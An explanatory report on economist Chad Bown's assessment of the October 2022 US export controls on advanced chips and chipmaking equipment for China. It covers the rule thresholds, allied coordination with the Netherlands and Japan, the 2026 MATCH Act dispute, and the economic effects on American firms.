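# Chad Bown on the US chip export controls of October 2022

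## What did the October 2022 rules do, and what did Bown see as new?

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced computer chips, parts for Chinese supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. BIS writes and enforces US export controls, which are rules that forbid selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. It revised the October 2022 rules in October 2023 and added to them in December 2024. In the December 2024 text, BIS dated the whole series from October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

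Chad Bown is a trade economist, a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE) in Washington and the host of the podcast Trade Talks. Bown's *Curriculum Vita* (2026) also lists him as chief economist of the State Department from January 2024 to January 2025, so he later worked for the government whose policy he had judged. His two main essays on the controls, from January and June 2023, predate that job.

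### What the rules restrict

BIS gave chiefly military reasons for the rules. In their legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its own citizens with artificial intelligence (AI). It also argued that its older controls were becoming less effective. Many applied only when a seller knew that a product would end up in a weapons programme, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which enlists civilian firms to modernise the armed forces, had made that harder to know.

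For chips, BIS set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both. It had to exchange data with other chips (memory aside) at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It also had to reach a processing score of 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits that each operation handles. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial, which led Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, to describe the licence requirement as a ban in practice. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

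Under the supercomputer rule, an exporter needs a licence for a chip or computer part if they know it will go into a supercomputer in China. This applies even to many parts that fall well short of the chip thresholds. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit calculations per second, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet.

The equipment controls also come in two layers. BIS put certain machines on its control list, among them tools that lay down very thin films of metal on a silicon wafer, and required a licence to send them anywhere in China. The second layer depends on the factory. A seller needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knows that it will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant that makes one of the following:

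- logic chips (processors) at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those generations;
- NAND memory, the kind that stores data in phones and laptops, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less.

A seller who did not know what a plant made still needed a licence for a narrower range of chipmaking goods. BIS also required licences for items that would help China build its own chipmaking equipment.

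The rules on "US persons" cover know-how and labour. An American needs a licence to ship, service or help deliver equipment for one of these advanced plants, even when the equipment is foreign and outside US export law. Allen explains that this has a real effect because makers of chip equipment send staff to the factory to advise, troubleshoot and repair, so a plant can own its machines and still depend on the supplier.

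Finally, the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. The chip never enters the United States, but TSMC's plant contains machines derived from controlled US technology. TSMC therefore needs a US licence if the chip meets the thresholds and TSMC knows it is bound for China. BIS wrote one such rule for advanced chips and another for supercomputers. A third covers a much wider range of goods and applies to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled US goods without a licence.

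BIS expected the rules to lead to about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, about 1,600 of them for chips and computers. It expected fewer than a hundred under the equipment rules, which drew most of Bown's attention.

### The A100, the A800 and the October 2023 update

The A100, a chip made by Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market for AI chips, met both conditions. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. (At 16 bits it performs 312 trillion, which gives the same score.) It exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 600 gigabytes per second, and its ordinary connection to the server adds another 64.

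Nvidia answered with the A800, a version for Chinese customers. It has the same processing score of 4,992, but Nvidia cut the link between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, for a total of 464. The A800 therefore met only one of the two conditions, and the chip control did not apply to it. A slower link matters because companies train large AI models by spreading the work over thousands of chips, but the reduction was too small to satisfy the government. An explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, quotes the BIS view that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

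On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer-rate condition and kept the processing score, under the name of total processing performance. It added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. It also began to distinguish chips for data centres from others, so as to go easier on gaming hardware. For exports to China the thresholds are these:

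| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | any | Licence, which BIS will usually deny |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, which BIS will usually deny |
| Data centre | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Application to BIS at least 25 days ahead |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Application to BIS at least 25 days ahead |
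| Other | 4,800 or more | any | Application to BIS at least 25 days ahead |

Accounts differ on which change brought the A800 under the controls. Administration officials credited the density threshold, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily, while CSET emphasises the removal of the transfer-rate test. CSET's explanation fits the arithmetic better, because the A800's score of 4,992 exceeds the old limit of 4,800 once link speed no longer counts. The chip would also have narrowly exceeded the density threshold, since its silicon measures 826 square millimetres and 4,992 ÷ 826 is about 6.04.

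Density matters more for chips that nobody had yet built. Half an A800 would score 2,496 on 413 square millimetres, well below 4,800. Two of these chips would do the work of one A800, but each would still need a licence because its density would be 6.04. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the measure in its summary as a way "to preempt future workarounds", which fits this reading better than the officials' remark about the A800.

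The update also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to purchases anywhere in the world by companies with a parent in China. It added more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client alert *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023).

### From tariffs to SMIC

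Bown's *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war with China* (2020) describes the earlier measures that led to these rules. In 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs on imports from China, including semiconductors, which drew the American chip industry into a trade war it had not asked for. In 2019 the administration put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List. American firms now needed a licence to sell to Huawei, but chip factories in other countries could still supply it. In 2020 BIS closed much of that gap with a foreign direct product rule written for Huawei. It also restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, that year.

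The Huawei rule was the model for the October 2022 rules. Allen writes that it forced HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, out of the market for several years, and that the 2022 rules used very similar means against the 28 listed organisations.

In *The Return of Export Controls*, Bown (2023) called the Trump administration's approach "a mess of policymaking". In 2019 and 2020, the Commerce Department was restricting sales of chips and equipment to China while the president's trade representative was telling Beijing to buy more of both under the Phase One trade agreement. Bown found the Biden administration's approach "at least coherent", because subsidies for new chip factories in the US would replace some of the sales that equipment makers lost in China.

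Bown had already set out a standard for judging such policies in *Export Controls: America's Other National Security Threat*, published in the spring of 2020. The threat in the title is the controls themselves. He warned that badly balanced controls would be ineffective, costly and diplomatically harmful. These problems tend to occur together. If a foreign competitor can supply the same product, the buyer can switch with little loss, while the American seller loses the business. If Washington then tries to stop the competitor by applying US law abroad, it creates a dispute with the competitor's government, which is often an ally.

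Export controls pass this test if the gain in security is real and large enough to justify their other effects. Even a government with a good motive can fail it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later acknowledged part of the problem. A member of Congress had passed on a company's warning that foreign products would fill the gap left by American ones, and BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it shared concerns about unilateral controls that create "an unlevel playing field for U.S. products and companies".

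### A whole industry as the target

Bown discussed the new rules in episode 170 of Trade Talks on 2 November 2022, less than four weeks after BIS announced them. He gave his own written judgement in January 2023 in *The Return of Export Controls*, an essay for Foreign Affairs. He saw the breadth of the rules as new. The earlier controls on Huawei and SMIC had each targeted a single company. He wrote that in October 2022 all indigenous Chinese chipmakers "were suddenly cut off from U.S. exports of the equipment and services" they needed to make high-end semiconductors.

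The legal text supports Bown's description, including his wording. To put an organisation on the Entity List, officials need "specific and articulable facts" about that organisation. The October 2022 factory rule requires no finding about anyone's conduct and applies according to what a plant makes. "Services" corresponds to the restriction on US persons. "Indigenous" is accurate because BIS agreed to consider applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or a friendly country, while Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial.

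The second new feature was that the policy was preventive. Bown described it as an effort to neutralise a "nascent" industry before it could supply the chips for better missiles and drones. Reports in July 2022 indicated that SMIC had developed advanced chips despite the controls of 2020. Bown wrote that these reports sharpened worries in Washington and led to the October announcement. In his account, the government turned to the whole sector after failing to hold back one firm. Allen tells a similar story about supercomputers. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, which then bought Intel's latest processors through shell companies and built new machines with them.

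Matthew Reynolds, of the economics programme at CSIS, Allen's think tank, also saw October 2022 as a break, but for a different reason. His *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* points to a speech of 16 September 2022 by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. For some 25 years, US controls had let rivals advance as long as they stayed a few generations behind. Sullivan announced that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Reynolds also noted an earlier measure that had affected every Chinese chipmaker at once. The Trump administration had persuaded the Dutch government to block exports to China of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the most advanced chips require and only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Bown's contrast between named firms and a whole industry is therefore slightly overstated. It does hold for the rules that BIS itself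 had written, and the Dutch measure covered only one machine and set no declared limit on what China might make.

"Preventive" also describes only part of what the rules did. Both CSIS authors observed that they were meant to push China's chipmakers back from the level they had already reached. SMIC was already making chips at 14 nanometres when the rules came out, and the factory rule denied that plant even older American equipment. Allen thought the aim was to shut the production line down.

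Bown's essay is mostly about the equipment half of the policy. It mentions the ban on chips but not the thresholds, and it never uses the words "artificial intelligence", although AI was prominent in BIS's justification for the rules. The emphasis on equipment makes sense for a trade economist. American firms shared that market with Dutch and Japanese competitors, so a control imposed by one country alone was most vulnerable there, and Bown built his argument on that point. The essay therefore does little to explain how Nvidia designed chips around the rules, which led to the October 2023 update.

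Bown did not later write a separate piece to fill that gap. His CV lists no column devoted to the update, and he joined the State Department about two months after it took effect. His paper with Dan Wang, *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, came out in autumn 2024, while he was still in office. By April 2026 he had returned to the subject as a podcast host, discussing subsidies, tariffs and export controls with Dan Kim, a former chief economist of the US chip subsidy programme, in *America's semiconductor policy and the AI race with China*.

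## Why did Bown think the United States could not succeed alone?

In October 2022 neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government had agreed to match the new US controls on chipmaking equipment. Bown argued in *The Return of Export Controls* that if only American firms stopped selling to China, their Dutch and Japanese competitors could take over the lost sales, a problem known as backfilling. The controls would then hurt American companies "without protecting national security".

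### An invented order

In an invented example, a Chinese chipmaker wants ten etching machines, which carve patterns into a silicon wafer. An American firm offers them at $5 million each, and a Japanese firm offers a comparable model at $5.2 million.

| Policy | American firm's sales | Japanese firm's sales | Machines China gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $50 million | none | 10 |
| US control only | none | $52 million | 10 |
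| US and Japanese controls | none | none | 0 |

The American firm loses $50 million whether the United States acts alone or both governments act. If the United States acts alone, the Chinese buyer still gets its machines but pays 4 percent more. The controls keep the machines out of China only if both governments impose them.

The result depends on three conditions that Bown's essay does not spell out. First, the Japanese machine must be a close substitute. If it processed half as many wafers an hour, the buyer would need twenty machines, at $104 million, and the US control would have a real effect even without Japanese help. Second, the Japanese firm must have spare capacity. If it could build only four extra machines a year, the last two would arrive in the third year. Third, the machine must contain no American parts or technology that would let Washington require a licence for it under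 the foreign direct product rule.

A chip plant needs many kinds of machines. If only American firms make one essential kind, the plant cannot run on Dutch and Japanese equipment alone, even if it can easily replace its other American machines.

### COCOM and Wassenaar

Bown also argued from the history of COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies founded in 1949. Its members met in secret to decide what they should not sell to the Soviet bloc, and their decisions had to be unanimous. The unanimity rule caused little trouble in the early years, because Europe and Japan were rebuilding after the war and the allies depended on American aid. The list of banned products largely followed American interests.

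By the 1980s the allies had leading manufacturers that stood to lose sales, so they wanted a shorter list of controlled exports than Washington did. They also suspected American officials of wording the list to block European and Japanese products but spare those of American competitors.

Congress responded to backfilling with a 1988 trade act that created a process for removing many of the US-only controls on products that COCOM partners had declined to restrict, so that American firms could compete for those sales again. The act, which followed the scandal over Toshiba and Kongsberg's illegal help with Soviet submarine propellers, also let Washington punish foreign firms for future breaches of COCOM rules. Bown saw a danger that harsher penalties for selling a listed product would make allies less willing to let the product onto the list. He left open whether the penalties would have damaged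 COCOM, because the Soviet Union soon collapsed and the members disbanded the committee in 1994.

The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, explain COCOM's better years somewhat differently. They think it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, long after Marshall Plan aid had ended, because Washington settled for a narrow list and generally deferred to partners who wanted few controls. The allies' dependence on the United States therefore cannot be the whole explanation. This matters for policy because Washington can still ask its allies to restrict less, even though it cannot recreate their postwar dependence.

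In another respect, their comparison strengthens Bown's case, because an ally that joins the controls today has far more to lose than COCOM's members did. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of COCOM members' trade, while China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

COCOM's successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Bown thought it unsuitable because Russia is a member, decisions need unanimous consent, and its founders meant it to target terrorists and rogue actors, not a major power. Even a unanimous decision would achieve little because, as Lind and Mastanduno explain, members keep a common list but each government decides for itself whether to allow a sale. The most advanced lithography machines, which print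 circuit patterns on wafers, are already on that list, but no member has to withhold them from China.

### Why Bown wanted consent

Even without its allies' agreement, Washington can try to stop backfilling by applying US law to their firms' machines. In the illustration, the Japanese firm would then need an American licence, which it would not get. Bown accepted that such rules might work for a time and could even help an ally, because a government that can blame Washington may escape some of China's retaliation. But he called them "unsustainable for an alliance with democracies such as Japan and the Netherlands". Leaders there have to convince their voters that the controls serve their own country's security, and they are not doing that when they blame Washington.

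A dispute over sanctions, which Bown's essay does not mention, supports his view that the United States could not succeed alone. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies too, while Europe was pursuing a pipeline project with the Soviets. Lind and Mastanduno recount that European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo and fulfil their contracts.

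They also describe the commercial risk that foreign firms will redesign their products to avoid American parts. They blame export restrictions for the fall in US satellite makers' share of the world market from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

Bown proposed that Washington and its allies agree on the same controls and enforce them together. The United States would have to persuade its allies that doing nothing would harm them more, collectively, than losing sales. That would require evidence, so he suggested new arrangements for sharing intelligence. Most of it would come from the United States, but he wanted allies to help stop American officials "from seeing threats that are not there". He thought trade and finance ministers should see the intelligence too, so that their policies did not undercut the controls.

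Bown also asked the United States to treat its allies better in trade policy generally. The Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate law of 2022, gave tax breaks for electric vehicles that discriminated against allied carmakers, and the allies feared a return of "America first". Because Congress had written that law, Bown wanted Congress to be an equal partner in working with allies.

Lind and Mastanduno advise against formal coordination through a new COCOM because it would make countries such as South Korea choose openly between the United States and China. Some might decline to join, and Washington would then feel pressure to penalise them. Their warning applies to Bown's proposal only if harmonised controls need a formal body, and he did not say what form the agreement should take.

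### The case for moving first

The Biden administration agreed with Bown that it would eventually need allies. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the weeks after the announcement, quotes officials who acknowledged that the unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The officials differed from Bown on how much the United States could do before its allies agreed.

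Talks earlier in 2022 had been inconclusive. Defenders of the rules argued that further negotiation would have given China time to prepare and to divide the allies, and that the United States should act while it still had the advantage. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, was confident of reaching a deal with the key allies before anyone could develop foreign equivalents of the American technology. The CSIS paper described the restricted American equipment as having "no foreign alternative".

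If this argument is right, the first condition in the illustration does not hold, because the buyer cannot find a close substitute. If a substitute takes three years to develop and an agreement takes one, the United States can move first without American firms losing much market share to foreign rivals. If a Japanese firm already sells an equivalent, it can begin backfilling at once. The availability of substitutes probably varies from machine to machine. The same CSIS paper reports complaints from companies that some of the rules covered widely available technologies that Chinese buyers could get from other suppliers.

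American leverage over foreign firms was also real. Washington could threaten to use it while it negotiated, and Bown's essay gives this little weight.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

Bown wrote on 24 January 2023 that agreement with the Dutch and Japanese governments "has proved elusive". The United States reached an agreement with them a few days later, but the three governments did not publish its terms.

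The Dutch government told parliament in March 2023 that national and international security required wider controls on chipmaking equipment. The government planned to propose them in multilateral talks and meanwhile act nationally and within the EU. From 1 September 2023, exporters needed a Dutch licence for the more capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines and for some equipment that deposits thin films on wafers. DUV machines are a generation behind the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the Dutch firm ASML already could not sell to China.

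Japan's controls took effect earlier, on 23 July 2023. They covered 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, etching and depositing films. Neither government named China as the target.

In *The Challenge of Export Controls*, his June article for the IMF's magazine, Bown (2023) mentioned the agreement in one sentence, as an example of controls that governments impose before any act of war, in this case in response to China's military-civil fusion policy. He did not discuss the agreement's scope or say whether it met the objection he had raised in January.

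The agreement partly meets that objection, because Dutch and Japanese firms could no longer freely supply the equipment on their governments' new lists. It also supports the American decision to move first, since both allies had rules in force within eleven months of the announcement. Bown was right that the United States needed a deal, but too pessimistic about its chances of getting one.

The allies may not have given the kind of consent Bown had in mind. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed only "under significant duress", with US extraterritorial powers as "hammers in the background". This is one unnamed official's account, but that official served in the administration that applied the pressure.

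Moving first also had a drawback. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Chinese firms stockpiled DUV machines and other technology in the months between the US controls and those of US partners. Allied suppliers could still sell to them during that time, much as Bown had feared. A joint announcement would have left no such gap, although news of long negotiations might have prompted the same stockpiling.

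### From agreement to ultimatum

The United States kept extending its controls over foreign-made products after the allies had joined. US export controls normally don't cover a foreign product if its American content is below a set share. In October 2023, BIS cut that share to zero for certain advanced lithography machines. In December 2024, it also claimed authority over some foreign-made equipment that contained even one chip made with US technology. It exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls, which rewarded cooperation while maintaining the threat of US restrictions.

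Lind and Mastanduno report that in 2025 the Trump administration pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from maintaining their machines in China. Maintenance was a gap in the allied controls because a ban on new sales does not affect machines that plants already own.

In April 2026, senators from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which aims to close such gaps by a fixed date. Its sponsors want to keep adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build themselves (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

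As introduced, the bill would work in stages:

- Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments would list the equipment and the plants concerned. They would start talks with the allied suppliers at once.
- Within 150 days, they would have to certify for each ally either that it had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking verifiable steps.
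- Where diplomacy had failed, Commerce would have to apply US controls to that ally's equipment and to its servicing at the listed plants.

Commerce could lift the controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones. Existing foreign-owned plants in China would be exempt from the countrywide ban on equipment.

Bown's view is close to the one in the bill's opening section, that a diplomatic agreement is "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". But an ally that knows what will happen on day 150 is negotiating under a threat. If it refuses, the United States resorts to the extraterritorial controls that Bown thought could not last.

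In answers to parliament in 2026, the Dutch government opposed the bill's extraterritorial effect and maintained that each country is responsible for its own export control law. It had taken a similar position on 1 December 2022, before it joined the American effort, when it described licences for dual-use goods as a national decision within a framework set by the EU (Dutch government 2022).

The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised these concerns with the US commerce secretary and members of Congress, as The Standard reported in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. In November 2026 his ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The bill would cover more DUV machines than the 2023 Dutch rules and tighten the limits on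 servicing DUV machines already in China.

The Dutch prefer to judge licences case by case and to cooperate voluntarily, rather than reject controls altogether, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That fits Bown's distinction between consent and compulsion but does not cleanly test it. ASML earns a large part of its revenue in China, so the Dutch government would have a commercial reason to resist even a request for voluntary cooperation.

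IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, which makes a ban on new sales less effective. But without maintenance from ASML, the share of usable chips at Chinese plants would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Only ASML, a Dutch company, can provide that service in full, so to stop it the United States needs either Dutch agreement or a way to compel it.

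By late November the bill's supporters had attached it to the annual US defence bill. Sjoerdsma told parliament that this made it much more likely to pass, and that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *Roundup* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. He also planned to seek support from other EU trade ministers. The bill was still not law on 7 December, and he was due in Washington that week for a last attempt to stop it, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026).

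## What economic effects did he expect, and what happened?

Two years before the October 2022 rules, Bown described what chip export controls might cost American firms. The Trump administration was then trying to cut Huawei off from chips, and he wrote about the damage in a PIIE column of 28 September 2020, *How Trump's Export Curbs on Semiconductors and Equipment Hurt the US Technology Sector*, and in a longer paper that December.

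### The costs he saw in 2020

The most obvious cost was lost sales. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, put sales to companies in China at more than a third of the US chip industry's revenue. American exporters had little power over these customers, because shipments from the United States made up only 5 percent of China's chip imports. (The two figures are compatible because many American companies have their chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere, and those chips count as the other countries' exports.)

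Lost sales also mean less money for research. The industry typically spends more than a tenth of its revenue on research and development, so a company that keeps to that ratio and loses $1 billion in sales will cut its research budget by at least $100 million. Bown therefore asked whether Washington should have kept China dependent on American chips. Under that strategy, American firms would have sold China everything except the most sophisticated chips and put the profits into research, while controls on equipment and design software held Chinese factories back. He left open whether it could last through a long geopolitical conflict.

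The October 2022 rules came fairly close to this alternative, since most Chinese buyers could still buy most ordinary chips. By Bown's reasoning, the rules should have cost chip designers less than a general ban would have.

Export controls can also reduce sales that they don't prohibit. If a Chinese factory cannot be sure that Washington will license spare parts next year, it has a reason to buy a Japanese machine today. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, warned in August 2020 that customers would come to see American supply as unreliable and would redesign their plants to avoid American technology. At that point, three months after the May 2020 controls, it reported a small loss of $17 million in sales to firms unrelated to Huawei.

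Bown had a recent example of how customers react to the threat of export restrictions. In July 2019 Japan announced possible restrictions on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers need. Japan never cut off the supply, but by 2020 a Korean firm, SK Materials, was reportedly making etching gas and preparing to make photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires. A lithography machine is much harder to copy than a gas, and Bown did not estimate how long it would take to develop substitutes for American equipment.

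Chinese companies also stockpiled. Under the Phase One trade agreement, China had promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021. Through October 2020, its purchases of chips and chipmaking equipment were higher, in relative terms, than its purchases of anything else in the deal. Bown thought the export controls were a more likely reason for this than compliance with the agreement. In *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, Bown and Wang (2024) named this stockpiling as one cause of the 2021 chip shortage, which temporarily shut some American car plants.

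### Subsidies in place of Chinese customers

In January 2023 Bown expected the October rules to cost American, Dutch and Japanese equipment makers some of their business, but he thought new factories at home could make up for part of the loss. The US CHIPS Act of August 2022 and Japanese and European subsidies paid chipmakers to build plants, which would need machines. He found Biden's policy more coherent than Trump's because the controls and the subsidies both favoured building advanced factories outside China.

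Bown expected Dutch and Japanese firms to lose sales under purely American controls but did not explain why, and the same essay warned that they might take over the American share. Both effects are possible. A Chinese plant that cannot replace an American machine may never open, and then it will not order a Dutch lithography machine either. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 added direct losses.

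The American subsidies were large relative to the cost of an advanced plant, which is about $20 billion. The CHIPS Act normally allowed up to $3 billion in federal spending per project, plus a 25 percent tax credit on capital expenses. If the full $20 billion qualified, the credit would be worth $5 billion, and the government could bear up to $8 billion, or 40 percent of the cost.

How much of this offset equipment makers' losses depends on how many of the plants would have been built anyway. TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Micron and other companies announced American projects before the government had awarded any money, though they said they expected federal funding. Bown and Wang note that the first award, $35 million to the defence contractor BAE Systems, came only in December 2023, fourteen months after the controls.

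The subsidies also did little for chip designers. A new factory in Arizona buys machines from Applied Materials or ASML, but it does not replace Nvidia's lost sales to Chinese data centres. Bown and Wang calculated from company reports that China accounted for roughly 30 percent of Nvidia's chip sales. Taxpayers bear the cost where subsidies do replace lost revenue.

In March 2020, the chip industry's trade association published a commissioned study estimating that the government would have to replace $49 billion of revenue if American firms lost Chinese device makers as customers. The CHIPS Act later provided $52 billion, of which $39 billion was for factories and $13 billion for research and training.

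### Controls as industrial policy

In their 2024 paper, Bown and Wang treated export controls as part of industrial policy, alongside subsidies, tariffs and the screening of foreign investment. They called the October 2022 rules "another policy designed to affect the location of semiconductor production". The rules made expanding plants in China less attractive to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, so these firms had to decide where to build next. Taiwan and South Korea passed larger tax credits in 2023 to keep that investment at home.

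Economists usually justify subsidies for chipmaking by the gains from concentration. Firms in one place share skilled workers, suppliers and knowledge, and their costs fall as they produce more. The new policies aimed instead to slow China down and spread production over more countries. Bown and Wang warned that spreading production out can sacrifice some of the gains from concentration. They also feared a glut if every government paid for new plants at once, and pointed out that nobody was coordinating these policies with China.

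The rules also shifted Chinese investment toward older types of chip, because they did not restrict the equipment for making them. These "legacy" chips go into cars and household appliances. They earn little profit, and Bown and Wang thought that state-supported Chinese plants could come to dominate the market, which might force the US government to respond again. The CHIPS Act had already set aside $2 billion for American production of such chips.

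Bown and Wang considered two futures for China's chip industry. In one, Chinese firms grow little because they cannot buy the equipment to make advanced chips. In the other, demand shifts towards the simpler chips used in electric vehicles and consumer electronics, and Chinese firms succeed by selling them in large volumes. The AI boom has made the second future less likely because it raised demand for the most advanced chips.

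### What the figures can show

Bown's trade columns came too early to measure the effects. He published one on 20 October 2022, thirteen days after the announcement, when the latest official monthly figures were for August. When he published another on 16 March 2023, the figures ran to January and covered only three full months under the rules. Bown and Wang report that the volume of US chip imports from China fell by about half in the three years after summer 2018. Tariffs on imports caused that fall, so it does not measure the effect of the export controls.

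Later trade figures are hard to interpret too, because the controls began as the chip market was declining after record sales in 2021 and 2022. Suppose US equipment exports to China fall by 30 percent in a year when exports to all other countries fall by 20 percent. If the two would otherwise have moved together, the slump explains 20 percentage points of the fall and the controls explain the other 10. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences.

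Stockpiling distorts even that comparison. A Chinese plant that needs ten machines a year and expects a ban might order forty at once. Exports would quadruple in the first year and then stop for three years, although the four-year total would not change. The controls would seem to have failed in the first year and to be devastating in the second. Chinese firms did buy ahead on a large scale, and according to IO+, the two memory makers stockpiled Dutch lithography machines. ASML's high sales in China therefore don't show that Bown was wrong to expect losses, because some of those machines would otherwise have been sold in later years.

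*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) uses the difference-in-differences method to compare patent applications in technology fields that US restrictions affected with those in other fields. American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12 to 40 percent in the affected fields relative to the others. Applications from Chinese inventors and from other foreigners did not decline significantly.

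A patent protects an invention only in the country that grants it, so a firm applies in China mainly when it expects to do business or face competitors there. The result suggests that American firms pulled back from China and others did not, which is the pattern Bown feared. But the study covers Washington's whole "small yard, high fence" policy of strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, and cannot isolate the effect of the October 2022 rules. It also measures patent applications, which may fall by more or less than sales.

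The evidence on research is more reassuring. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no negative effect of the controls on innovation. It also cites a Reuters report from May 2025 that Nvidia's shares rose because it had lost fewer sales to new restrictions on China than investors feared. Both findings come from a period when AI companies elsewhere were buying every advanced chip they could get. They show that the controls did not leave these firms short of research money, but the firms might have spent more on research if they had also had Chinese customers.

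The controls also affected only part of the Chinese business that Bown had counted in 2020. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, describes the American measures as a limited set. American firms stood to lose a third of the industry's revenue if they left China altogether, which the October rules did not require.

On this evidence, Bown identified the right costs, but the damage to leading chip designers was milder than a reader of his 2020 paper would have expected. His optimism about subsidies is harder to judge. The AI boom and the CHIPS Act both encouraged chipmakers to build new plants during the same period, so the equipment orders from those plants are not all due to the Act.

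### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese suppliers the customers they had lacked. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says that broad, unilateral controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American equipment. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) makes the same argument about AI chips, although it praises the Biden administration for bringing Japan and the Netherlands into the equipment controls. This combination of selling more chips while restricting chipmaking equipment resembles the alternative Bown raised in 2020.

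Bown and Wang were more cautious. They thought the controls made it "undeniably more difficult" for China to catch up, but also gave Chinese firms an incentive to buy domestic chips and work harder on the technology they could no longer import. They compared this with the 1986 US-Japan chip agreement, which limited Japanese exports and raised prices. Newcomers took advantage, with South Korea's share of US chip imports growing from 6 percent in 1987 to 16 percent in 1999 and Taiwan's doubling to 9 percent in the ten years to 1999.

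New customers matter because chipmakers learn from production. A study of memory chips that Bown and Wang cited found that unit costs fell by 20 percent each time a firm's cumulative output doubled. At that rate, a Chinese firm whose unit cost is $10 after making a million chips will have a unit cost of $6.40 after making four million (10 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the controls shift orders from Micron to that firm, it will reach four million sooner.

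The comparison with 1986 has a weakness, though, because Korean and Taiwanese firms grew with foreign help. Micron licensed technology to Samsung, and TSMC made chips designed by Philips. The October 2022 rules gave Chinese firms a protected market but also took away the foreign machines and engineers they needed to make advanced chips.

Defenders of the controls reply that China had chosen self-sufficiency long before them. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points to a Chinese plan of September 2015, published more than two years before the United States restricted chip sales to the telecoms firm ZTE. The plan aimed to replace imports with Chinese products in key industries by 2025, and it set market-share targets for chipmaking equipment.

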